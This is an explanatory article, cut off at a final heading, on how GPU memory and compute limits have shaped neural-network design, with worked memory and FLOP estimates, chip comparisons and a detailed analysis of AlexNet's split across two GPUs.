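# How memory and compute limits shape neural-network architectures, from AlexNet's two GPUs onward

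## What a neural network demands of a chip

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training and running a network both consist mainly of multiplying and adding numbers. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Most of it takes place on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of operations at once and were first built to draw images for games.

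A chip limits a network in four ways. Its memory capacity is the number of bytes its memory can hold. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between that memory and the units that do arithmetic. Its arithmetic speed is the number of FLOPs it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. The speed of the links between chips also matters, because the largest networks need many chips. Designers have often chosen a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, to suit whichever of these was scarcest. An early example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which its designers split in two to fit on a pair of graphics cards with 3 GB of memory each. The scarcest resource has changed since then, and it can differ between training a model and running it.

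### One layer, forward and backward

A network is a stack of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies a list of d numbers by a d×d table of weights, then applies a non-linear function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. (Without that last step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication.) Each output is a weighted sum of all d inputs, which takes d multiplications and about as many additions. The d outputs together take 2d² FLOPs, or two per weight. If a batch of B lists goes through at once, the lists form the columns of a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two matrices, which takes 2Bd² FLOPs.

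Running a finished network, called inference, requires only this forward pass from the first layer to the last. Training adds a backward pass. The computer compares the output with the desired answer, then works back through the layers to find the gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. A rule called the optimizer then adjusts each weight a little. For each layer, the backward pass takes two matrix multiplications, each the same size as the forward one. One produces the gradients of the layer's weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer.

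Training therefore takes about six FLOPs per weight per example, compared with two for inference. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modelling machine-learning hardware, states the rule as 6PD, for P parameters and D pieces of training text. Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion pieces, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A single H100, NVIDIA's leading GPU of 2022, would need about 200 years at full speed to perform them.

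### Convolutional networks and Transformers

A convolutional network, the type that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, reuses the same few weights across an image. A filter of perhaps 3×3 weights per colour channel slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, and a layer contains many such filters. Software can rewrite this as a matrix multiplication in which every position counts as a separate input, so even a single image behaves like a large batch. The weights take little space compared with the outputs. A first layer with 64 filters of 3×3 on a colour image of 224×224 pixels has 1,728 weights, excluding biases, and produces 3.2 million numbers.

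A Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector of h numbers. In the attention half of a layer, three weight matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions, and each token receives an average of the values weighted by those proportions. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) writes this as softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where dₖ is the length of a key. A fourth matrix mixes the result. The feed-forward block then widens each vector to 4h numbers and shrinks it back to h. Attention has 4h² weights and the feed-forward block has 8h². The table of scores contains no weights,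 but its size grows with the square of the sequence length.

### What training keeps in memory

Training has to store four kinds of data: the weights, their gradients, the optimizer's state, and the activations, which are the intermediate values computed for a particular input. Most activations have to stay in memory from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, because the gradient of a layer's weights depends on that layer's input.

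The first three depend only on the number of parameters. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted them for the usual recipe, in which the passes use 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). The optimizer in their count is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Per parameter the bill is:

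- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for the 16-bit gradient
- 12 bytes for the optimizer: a 32-bit copy of the weight and the two averages, at 4 bytes each

Training keeps an extra, higher-precision copy of each weight because a single update can be thousands of times smaller than the weight, and 16-bit rounding would erase it. In total, training takes 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 1.5 billion parameters, so its weights fill 3 GB, but training it takes at least 24 GB before any activations are stored.

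Activations depend on the input as well. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) add up what each operation in one Transformer layer must save and get sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes, where s is the sequence length, b the batch size, h the width of the vectors and a the number of attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step. A network with L layers needs L times as much. Doubling the batch size also doubles the activations, and doubling the sequence length more than doubles them because the table of attention scores grows with the square of the length.

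Estimates of total activation memory vary with what the software saves. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate about 60 GB for GPT-2 with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each. The formula gives nearly 290 GB for GPT-2's dimensions (48 layers, a width of 1,600 and 25 heads), of which about 200 GB is attention scores and related data. By either estimate, activations take up more memory than everything else.

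This is not always the case, though. Sohoni, Aberger and colleagues profiled an image classifier and a translation model in *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019). In both, activations took the most memory and weights the least, which they attribute partly to the habit of using the largest batch that fits. In a Transformer, the weights of a layer grow with h², while most of its activations grow only with h. Leaving aside the attention scores, activations take as much memory as the 16 bytes per parameter when the batch contains about 5.6h tokens, or 9,000 for GPT-2. A wider model, or a smaller batch on each chip, increases the share taken by the 16 bytes per parameter.

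Inference needs far less memory than training. It doesn't need gradients or the optimizer's records, and each layer's activations can be discarded once the next layer has used them. The weights must still be stored, and a Transformer that is generating text also keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 with 80 GB of memory can run a model of just under 40 billion parameters, but can only train one of less than 5 billion.

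### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

A network that fits in memory can still be slow, because its weights must also move from memory to the arithmetic units. The useful measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs performed per byte moved. With 16-bit weights and a batch of B inputs, the earlier d×d layer performs 2Bd² FLOPs and reads 2d² bytes of weights, so its intensity is about B. The inputs and outputs add another 4Bd bytes, which makes the exact figure B/(1 + 2B/d). For a layer 8,192 numbers wide and a batch of 300, the exact figure is about 280, so B is a close enough estimate. The estimate fails for narrow layers, because intensity can never exceed d/2 however large the batch.

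The roofline model compares this figure with the chip's peak speed and bandwidth. Moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, and the arithmetic takes at least the number of FLOPs divided by the peak speed. Hardware can overlap the two, so the slower one determines the minimum running time. On a graph of speed against intensity, the attainable speed rises in a straight line until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The intensity at which it levels off is called the ridge point, or break-even intensity, and equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth in bytes per second. Work below that intensity is memory-bound, and work above it is compute-bound. Real programs run slower than these limits allow, so *MLSYSIM* multiplies the peak by an efficiency factor that depends on the workload.

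On an H100, reading the 8,192-wide layer's 134 MB of weights takes 40 microseconds, while the arithmetic for one input takes 0.14 microseconds. With a batch of one, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. The batch could include about 290 more inputs and take almost no extra time, because they would all use the same read of the weights.

Language models run into this whenever they generate text. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so every token counts towards B. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, so B is only the number of conversations the chip serves at once. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by timing the smallest version of GPT-2 against BERT-Base, a Transformer of nearly the same size that processes all its tokens together. The two need similar numbers of FLOPs, but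 GPT-2 took much longer at every sequence length because its arithmetic intensity was orders of magnitude lower. The test ran on an ordinary Intel processor with a batch of one, the least favourable case for decode. Large batches largely remove the disadvantage, according to the paper.

### Three chips compared

The break-even point has moved a long way since AlexNet, which ran on the GTX 580, a gaming card with 1.58 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) and 192 GB/s of memory bandwidth, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. The H100 has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, which it reads at 3.35 TB/s. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s for it in BF16, a 16-bit format, but only when half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. Without this "sparsity", the figure halves to about 989 TFLOP/s, according to NVIDIA's H100 datasheet (2024). The third chip, Rubin,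 which NVIDIA has in full production in 2026, has 288 GB of memory and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth.

The table gives each chip's balance in several number formats, from 32 bits (FP32) down to 4 bits (NVFP4), without sparsity. The break-even batch applies when the weights are stored in the same format as the arithmetic.

| Chip and format | Peak TFLOP/s | Break-even, FLOPs per byte | Break-even batch | Memory per TFLOP/s |
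|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (3 GB version), FP32 | 1.58 | 8 | 16 | 1,900 MB |
| H100, FP32 | 67 | 20 | 40 | 1,190 MB |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 295 | 295 | 81 MB |
| Rubin, FP32 | 130 | 7 | 14 | 2,200 MB |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 208 | 208 | 72 MB |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 911 | 456 | 16 MB |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 1,823 | 456 | 8 MB |

Between the GTX 580 and the H100 in BF16, break-even intensity rose about 36-fold and memory per unit of arithmetic fell by a factor of more than 20. Part of that fall comes from the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which need half the space. The GTX 580 could hold about 470 million weights per TFLOP/s, compared with 40 million for the H100 in BF16 and 16 million for Rubin in NVFP4.

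Surprisingly, the FP32 rows show that Rubin has almost the same balance in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as a gaming card from 2010. The imbalance comes from NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, which are special circuits for matrix multiplication, and from ever shorter number formats. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while each of the first Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, performed 64 of both (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). A network benefits only if its work consists of large matrix multiplications in short formats, and the chip is much slower for an architecture that needs anything else.

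### How the balance has shifted over time

Concern about memory is older than deep learning. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for the growing gap in speed between processors and the memory that feeds them. Both were improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster. Gholami and colleagues found that in server hardware over the past 20 years, peak FLOP/s grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the two decades, that compounds to roughly 60,000-fold for arithmetic, 100-fold for memory bandwidth and 30-fold for link bandwidth.

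Later and narrower datasets also show speed growing faster than memory, but they differ on the size of the gap. Across the 47 accelerators in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), speed doubled every 2.3 years (1.8-fold per two years), and memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every 4 years (1.4-fold). Del Sozzo and colleagues, who follow NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs through 2025, find that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years (2.6-fold per two years) and memory size and bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years (1.5-fold). Much of the difference in speed growth comes from how they count Tensor Cores. Epoch AI treats the move from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit Tensor Cores as a separate tenfold jump, while Del Sozzo and colleagues include it in the trend. The second method is probably the better guide to the speed a network builder could actually use.

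From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, BF16 speed rose 4.0-fold, memory bandwidth 5.7-fold, memory capacity 3.6-fold and the speed of NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip link 3.3-fold. FP8 speed rose 8.8-fold, so memory bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic but slower than 8-bit arithmetic. Rubin's 4-bit format, NVFP4, is nearly 18 times as fast as the H100's fastest format.

The choice of number format can reverse the conclusion about whether compute is outgrowing bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, illustrate the memory wall with NVIDIA's 64-bit speed, which grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. The gap has since narrowed sharply for 64-bit arithmetic. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) puts the 64-bit break-even at 10.1 FLOPs per byte on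 the H100 and 1.5 on Rubin, using an earlier and slightly higher bandwidth figure for Rubin. NVIDIA has used the chip area for shorter formats instead, and the forecast still holds for those.

Memory capacity has been harder to increase than bandwidth. Rubin has more than twice the bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra, but the same 288 GB of memory. Bandwidth can be increased by adding wires, and the latest generation of HBM has 2,048 data pins per stack, up from 1,024 in earlier generations. Capacity depends on how many bits fit on a memory die and how many dies fit in a stack, and Ma and Patterson report that growth in bits per die is slowing. Die capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but the current quadrupling, which began in 2014, will take more than ten.

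These rates are all per chip. The world's stock grows much faster because manufacturers also ship more chips each year. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The mix of hardware also seems to be shifting towards memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes an index from November 2026 that rates chips on memory and links as well as FLOP/s. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

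### When a constraint binds

The binding constraint is the resource that runs out first, so doubling it would allow a better model, while doubling any other would not. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB of memory before activations, but a single H100 has only 80 GB. Memory capacity is the binding constraint, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not help. Running the model takes only 14 GB, which fits, but generating each token for a single user requires reading all 14 GB. The reading takes 4.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.014, so memory bandwidth limits the speed to about 240 tokens per second. When the same chip processes a prompt of 2,000 tokens, arithmetic speed is the limit.

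Too little memory capacity stops a job altogether unless someone rearranges it, whereas too little bandwidth or arithmetic only makes it slow, which may be acceptable if the builder has enough time and money. The limits also interact, so it can be hard to tell which one is holding a job back. A shortage of capacity looked like slow arithmetic when Rajbhandari and colleagues trained a model of 60 billion parameters on 64 to 400 GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed. Their system divided the gradients and the optimizer's records, 14 of the 16 bytes per parameter, among the GPUs, so each additional GPU freed memory on the others. The freed memory held larger batches, which kept the arithmetic units busier.

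Once a model fits in memory, computing speed can become the limit. The same group calculated that the 16 TB needed to train a trillion-parameter model would fit across 1,024 GPUs of 2019, at 16 GB each. They did not try to train one, because at the speed of those chips the training could have taken more than a year.

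## AlexNet: one network cut to fit two 3 GB cards

AlexNet was limited by both memory capacity and arithmetic speed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, trained on two NVIDIA GPUs. The network learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the team averaged the predictions of seven such networks. The correct label was missing from their five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A single AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2 percent.

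AlexNet's two GPUs, GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each, were in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by "the amount of memory available on current GPUs" and by how long they were willing to train it. Training took five to six days. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve their results.

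The paper lists the network's unusual features in order of importance, and the division across two GPUs comes second. The first is the use of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a non-linear function that replaces negative values with zero. ReLUs also saved training time. On a smaller image dataset, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25 percent training error six times faster than the same network with the S-shaped tanh function, then the standard choice. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older functions.

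### The eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a map, a grid of numbers with one entry for each position in the image. The designers split each layer's filters evenly between two GPUs, so each GPU also holds half of the maps. They let the GPUs exchange maps only at certain layers.

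The filter shapes show where the GPUs exchange data. A filter's third dimension is the number of maps it reads. Layer 1 produces 96 maps, but layer 2's filters are only 48 deep because they read just the maps on their own GPU. Layer 3's filters are 256 deep and read all of layer 2's maps. Layers 4 and 5 again read only half of the previous layer's 384 maps.

| Layer | Filters or connections | Input comes from | Output per image | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (millions) |
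|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 of 11×11×3 | the image | 55×55×96 | 0.03 | 105 |
| 2 | 256 of 5×5×48 | own GPU | 27×27×256 | 0.31 | 224 |
| 3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | both GPUs | 13×13×384 | 0.88 | 150 |
| 4 | 384 of 3×3×192 | own GPU | 13×13×384 | 0.66 | 112 |
| 5 | 256 of 3×3×192 | own GPU | 13×13×256 | 0.44 | 75 |
| 6 | 9,216 to 4,096 | both GPUs | 4,096 | 37.7 | 38 |
| 7 | 4,096 to 4,096 | both GPUs | 4,096 | 16.8 | 17 |
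| 8 | 4,096 to 1,000 | both GPUs | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 61.0 | 724 |

The maps shrink between some layers. Layer 1 applies its filters only at every fourth pixel, and max-pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5 keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood at every second position. Layers 1 and 2 also normalise their outputs before pooling, scaling down a value when nearby maps have large values at the same position. The 2012 text gives layer 1 as 253,440 outputs, which cannot be divided into 96 equal square maps. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* corrects this to 290,400, or 55×55×96.

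AlexNet's convolutional layers have 4 percent of the weights but account for 92 percent of the arithmetic, because each weight is applied at hundreds or thousands of positions. The fully connected layers hold the other 96 percent of the weights and use each one only once per image.

### Arithmetic and traffic

At two FLOPs per multiply-add, one forward pass takes 1.45 billion FLOPs, and training on an image takes three times as much, about 4.3 billion. Krizhevsky and colleagues went through the 1.2 million images roughly 90 times, for a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The true figure is nearer 4.5 × 10¹⁷, since layer 1 doesn't have to pass gradients to an earlier layer. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ because it rounds the forward pass up to a billion multiply-adds.

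Two GTX 580s have a combined peak of 3.16 TFLOP/s, or 1.4 to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs over the five to six days of training. The training used about 30 percent of that. At the same efficiency, one card would have needed 10 to 12 days. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that a quad-core processor of the time, with an eighth of one card's arithmetic speed, would have taken well over a month. Memory bandwidth was probably not the main obstacle, because the batch was 128 images and even the fully connected layers need a batch of only about 16 to keep a GTX 580's arithmetic units busy.

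The split also determined how much data passed between the cards. In the forward pass, layer 3 on each card reads the half of layer 2's output on the other card. After pooling, the whole output is 13×13×256 numbers per image. At 4 bytes per number and 128 images per batch, 22 MB cross the link, half in each direction. If layers 2, 4 and 5 had also read maps from both cards, the total for the convolutional layers would have been 124 MB. The fully connected layers add 9 MB in either case. The backward pass sends gradients of the same size in the opposite direction, so a full training step moves about 62 MB, compared with 267 MB if every layer had exchanged data.

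The designers wrote that choosing where the GPUs communicate let them tune the traffic until it was an acceptable fraction of the computation. Communicating at every layer might have been acceptable too. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) gives about 6 GB/s as the full speed of a PCI Express 2.0 connection between GPUs. At that speed, AlexNet's 62 MB of traffic takes 10 milliseconds, and the 267 MB needed to communicate at every layer takes 44. A training step lasted 500 to 600 milliseconds, so the extra traffic would have added about 6 percent to it. This estimate leaves out any time the cards spent waiting for each other, and the link in a home computer may have been slower.

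The missing connections saved much more in arithmetic. A filter that reads half as many maps needs half as many multiplications, so the split halves the work in layers 2, 4 and 5. Without the split, a forward pass would take 1,135 million multiply-adds instead of 724 million, and training at the same efficiency would have taken eight or nine days.

To measure the benefit of the second card, the team trained a smaller network on one GPU, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. The two-GPU network's top-1 error, the share of images for which its best guess was wrong, was 1.7 percentage points lower, and its top-5 error was 1.2 points lower. It also trained slightly faster.

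According to a footnote, this comparison favours the one-GPU network, which was larger than half of AlexNet. Most of AlexNet's weights connect layer 5 to layer 6, so the team left layer 5 and the fully connected layers at full size to keep the number of parameters about the same. The filter shapes imply that the smaller network had 98 percent of AlexNet's weights and did 54 percent of its arithmetic. That would explain the training times, because each card in the pair did 8 percent less arithmetic than the single card. The gain in accuracy therefore came from more filters and more computation, with hardly any more weights to store.

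### Whether the network fitted on one card

Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two GPUs because, they wrote, the training set was large enough to train networks "too big to fit on one GPU". The layer sizes allow a rough check of whether memory required the split. AlexNet used 32-bit numbers throughout and the momentum optimizer, which keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. Each parameter therefore takes 12 bytes: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 4 for the average.

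| Stored during training, for a batch of 128 | MB |
|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and momentum | 732 |
| Outputs of the eight layers | 338 |
| Normalised outputs of layers 1 and 2 | 244 |
| Pooled maps | 63 |
| Input images | 77 |
| Total | about 1,450 |

This is less than half of what one card could hold. *vDNN* (Rhu, Gimelshein and colleagues, 2016), a paper about moving activations out of GPU memory during training, reports an even lower figure for AlexNet, 1.1 GB. Synced's *How to train a very large and deep model on one GPU* (2017) gives the same figure for a batch of 128.

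The lower figure probably omits the gradients and momentum for the fully connected weights. Rhu and colleagues place 81 percent of AlexNet's memory in the layers before the fully connected ones, which leaves about 0.2 GB for the rest, and a single copy of the fully connected weights takes 0.23 GB. Adding gradients and momentum for the whole network would bring the total to about 1.6 GB.

Their software also saved memory on activations. It applied the ReLU in place, writing each result over its input. For the gradients of the activations, it reused two buffers, each the size of the largest layer, throughout the backward pass. Some convolution methods need extra working memory, but the most memory-efficient one does not.

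A program without these memory savings can need about 3.1 GB, roughly the whole capacity of a GTX 580. Keeping a separate gradient for every activation adds 0.64 GB to the 1.45 GB in the table. Storing the values before and after each ReLU, with gradients for both, adds another 0.67 GB. The normalisation step may also save its denominators (0.24 GB), and the next batch of images may already be in memory (0.08 GB).

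The team's software was evidently closer to this second case. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported in 2012 slides that it used about 2 GB on each GPU, or 4 GB in all. Both cards held a copy of the input images, and the program copied the next batch to the GPUs while they worked on the current one. Removing the duplicates would have saved only about 0.15 GB, so the same program would still have needed well over 3 GB to train the whole network on one card.

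*Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (Yadan, Adams and colleagues, 2013) also suggests that the network was close to the limit. The group trained AlexNet on 6 GB NVIDIA Titan cards and could not fit more than 256 images in a batch. If the next size they tried was 512, their software would have needed between 2.0 and 3.4 GB for a batch of 128.

So the network was too big for one card with the software its designers had, but a program that used less memory could probably have trained it in 3 GB. The designers may have been able to save some memory even then. Krizhevsky's earlier single-GPU program, *cuda-convnet*, had an option to conserve GPU memory, which was off by default and carried the warning "slower". Hsu reports that Krizhevsky extended this program to several GPUs for AlexNet. The Computer History Museum released the 2012 source code in March 2025, but its announcement has no memory figures.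 Someone could settle the question by running the code on a single card with more memory and recording how much it allocates.

The memory limit alone did not require a change to the architecture. With data parallelism, each card would have held all the weights and processed 64 of the 128 images. By the count in the table, that takes about 1.1 GB per card, and every filter could have taken every map as input. But the cards would have had to exchange gradients for all 61 million weights, 244 MB in each direction for every batch. Small batches also waste computing power, and Yadan and colleagues found that 64 or fewer images left a Titan's cores underused.

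### Dividing the work layer by layer

Yadan and colleagues compared the two ways of dividing AlexNet by measuring how long each took to make 100 passes through the training set, with the batch size fixed at 256 images.

| Titan GPUs | Division | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.5 |
| 2 | model parallelism | 6.6 |
| 2 | data parallelism | 7.0 |
| 4 | data parallelism | 7.2 |
| 4 | both | 4.8 |

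With two GPUs, AlexNet's own method was only slightly faster than data parallelism. With four GPUs, pure data parallelism was slower than with two, because each GPU had just 64 images but still had to exchange gradients for every weight. Combining the two methods was fastest, but four GPUs were still only 2.2 times as fast as one.

Krizhevsky improved on this in 2014 by using data parallelism for the convolutional layers and model parallelism for the fully connected ones. In data parallelism, the GPUs exchange gradients, so the traffic depends on the number of weights, and the method is efficient when a layer does a lot of computation per weight. A convolutional weight in AlexNet takes part in 285 multiply-adds per image on average, while a fully connected weight takes part in one. In model parallelism, the GPUs exchange activations, so it is efficient when a layer does a lot of computation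 per activation. This suits the fully connected layers, which have few activations to send.

Each GPU holds a full copy of the convolutional weights and a slice of the fully connected layers. It runs its own batch of 128 images through the convolutional layers. The GPUs then take turns sending their last convolutional layer's output to all the others, and together they process that batch through the fully connected layers. While they compute on one batch, the next GPU sends its output, which hides most of the transfer time. The backward pass reverses these steps. Finally, the GPUs combine their gradients for the convolutional weights, which is quick because there are so few of these weights.

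This arrangement doesn't need AlexNet's split. Krizhevsky tested it on a version with a single "tower", in which every filter takes all the previous layer's maps as input. To offset the extra connections, he cut the first two layers from 96 and 256 filters to 64 and 192. He says the result has 0.2 percent more parameters than the original, but the filter counts in his footnote (64, 192, 384, 384 and 256) would make it 1.4 percent more. With 256 filters in the fourth layer, the increase would be 0.2 percent, so the second 384 is probably a misprint.

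The table gives his results for 90 passes on NVIDIA K20 GPUs. With more GPUs, the combined batch grows, which tends to reduce accuracy. In the runs marked "128", he limited this loss by updating the fully connected weights after every 128 images instead of once per combined batch.

| GPUs | Batch, convolutional layers | Batch, fully connected layers | Top-1 error | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
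| 1 | 128 | 128 | 42.33% | 98.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 256 | 256 | 42.63% | 50.2 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 256 | 128 | 42.27% | 50.9 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 512 | 512 | 42.59% | 26.2 | 3.74 |
| 4 | 512 | 128 | 42.44% | 26.8 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 43.28% | 15.7 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 128 | 42.86% | 15.9 | 6.16 |

Four GPUs were 3.7 times as fast as one, compared with the 2.2 times that Yadan and colleagues got. Krizhevsky's single-GPU run was also much faster than that of Yadan's group, which needed 227 hours for 90 passes by his conversion of their figure. Their card, a Titan, was if anything faster than his, so most of the difference must come from the software. That difference is larger than the gain from a second GPU.

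Eight GPUs gave a smaller return, partly because of the fully connected layers. When eight GPUs share a 4,096×4,096 layer, each needs 2.1 microseconds per image for arithmetic and 2.7 microseconds to receive the inputs. The links between the machine's two groups of four GPUs were also slower. Krizhevsky's suggestions for going beyond eight included changing the network again by removing some connections in the fully connected layers. He also suggested bringing back a restricted split in the convolutional layers, as in the 2012 network, so that the combined batch would not have to grow so much.

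### Colour on one card, black and white on the other

The split led the filters on the two GPUs to specialise differently, which the designers had not planned. Plots of the 96 filters in layer 1 showed that the 48 on one GPU mostly ignored colour, while most of the 48 on the other responded to particular colours. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which GPU held the colour filters could change. Both sets of filters read the same image, so nothing in the design assigned colour to either GPU.

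*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found the same division in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other networks whose first few layers had two separate branches, and in such networks trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. The paper proposes that a feedback loop causes it. If the first layer of a branch happens to detect slightly more colour, the second layer of that branch gets better inputs for building colour features, and training then favours still more colour detectors in the first layer.

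That would explain why the branches specialise, but not why they always divide the same way. Voss and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks already contain the division. To test this, they examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that has no branches in those layers. They ignored the signs of the weights and applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, meaning that the two kinds tended to connect to different filters in the next layer, even though every connection was available. A version of InceptionV1 trained on the Places dataset gave the same result.

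The second-strongest pattern appeared to separate fine detail from coarse, which suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide by level of detail. The group built a small network with four branches in its first layer, and the branches did divide this way: fine black-and-white detail, medium and mostly black-and-white detail, medium colour detail, and coarse colour.

This is good evidence for the first layers, though it comes from only a few networks and does not show directly that the branches grow out of the weaker division in an unsplit network. The evidence is less clear for AlexNet's later layers, where Voss and colleagues found dozens of small clusters of related filters instead of one overall division, and could not rule out that these patterns were noise. If combining colour and black-and-white filters adds little this early in the network, the cut in layer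 2 removed connections that would have been little used, which may be one reason it did so little harm.

### Fewer connections, similar accuracy

*Deep Roots*, by Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues, tested whether AlexNet's missing connections reduce its accuracy. It compared versions of the network whose convolutional layers had different numbers of filter groups, which are sets of filters that each read only their own share of the maps. AlexNet's two GPUs correspond to two groups. The two-group network's top-5 error on the validation images was about 1 percent lower than that of the network without groups, and the four-group version's error was comparable.

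Based on its filter shapes, AlexNet has 2.33 million convolutional weights, 38 percent fewer than the 3.75 million it would have without its two filter groups. Across the whole network the reduction is only 2 percent, because the fully connected layers are the same in both versions. *Deep Roots* states that grouping reduces the number of connection weights by about 57 percent, which matches neither figure.

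The 57 percent seems to refer to arithmetic, since the ungrouped network needs 1,135 million multiply-adds per image, 57 percent more than AlexNet's 724 million. The paper's graph of these models also suggests this. Its horizontal axis is labelled as parameters but runs from about 0.6 to 1.2 billion, which is far too many for a network with 61 million weights but about right for multiply-adds. AlexNet therefore does 36 percent less arithmetic than the ungrouped network.

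This error does not affect the accuracy result, but a 1 percent difference between individual training runs is too small to show that grouping improves a network. The result does show that the cut reduced AlexNet's accuracy little, if at all. Ioannou and colleagues suggest that few filters need the output of every filter before them, and that limiting the connections can reduce overfitting, the tendency to memorise training examples. Overfitting was a serious problem for AlexNet, which had about 50 weights for every training image.

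Grouping also works on a single GPU. *cuda-convnet*, the single-GPU program that AlexNet's software developed from, already supported layers whose filters read only some of the input maps. Designers could therefore use groups just to save arithmetic, as Ioannou and colleagues later did in newer networks.

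## Convolutional networks designed to a budget of operations

AlexNet was split across two GPUs for lack of memory, but by 2013 researchers could train it on a single 6 GB card, and within a few years cards had 12 GB. Designers used the extra memory for networks that did far more arithmetic. VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, takes 15.3 billion multiply-adds per image, 21 times as many as AlexNet. At that scale, designers began to state explicit limits on training time and on the computation needed to run the finished network. Memory for activations still limited batch size and depth.

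GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest, was designed to an explicit computational budget. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) limited most of their designs to 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image so that the networks would be practical to use. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, list GoogLeNet's top-5 error as 9.15 percent and VGG-16's as 9.33 percent. GoogLeNet was therefore about as accurate as VGG-16 with a tenth of the arithmetic.

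Kaiming He and colleagues introduced ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. Without these shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one, so hardware was not the only obstacle to depth. The shortcuts made deeper networks more accurate, and computation became the main concern. For networks of 50 layers or more, the team switched to a block that needs less computation, citing "the training time that we can afford". Their 152-layer network takes 11.3 billion multiply-adds, fewer than VGG-16.

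(Most papers on these networks use "FLOPs" to mean multiply-adds.)

### One layer at an eighth of the cost

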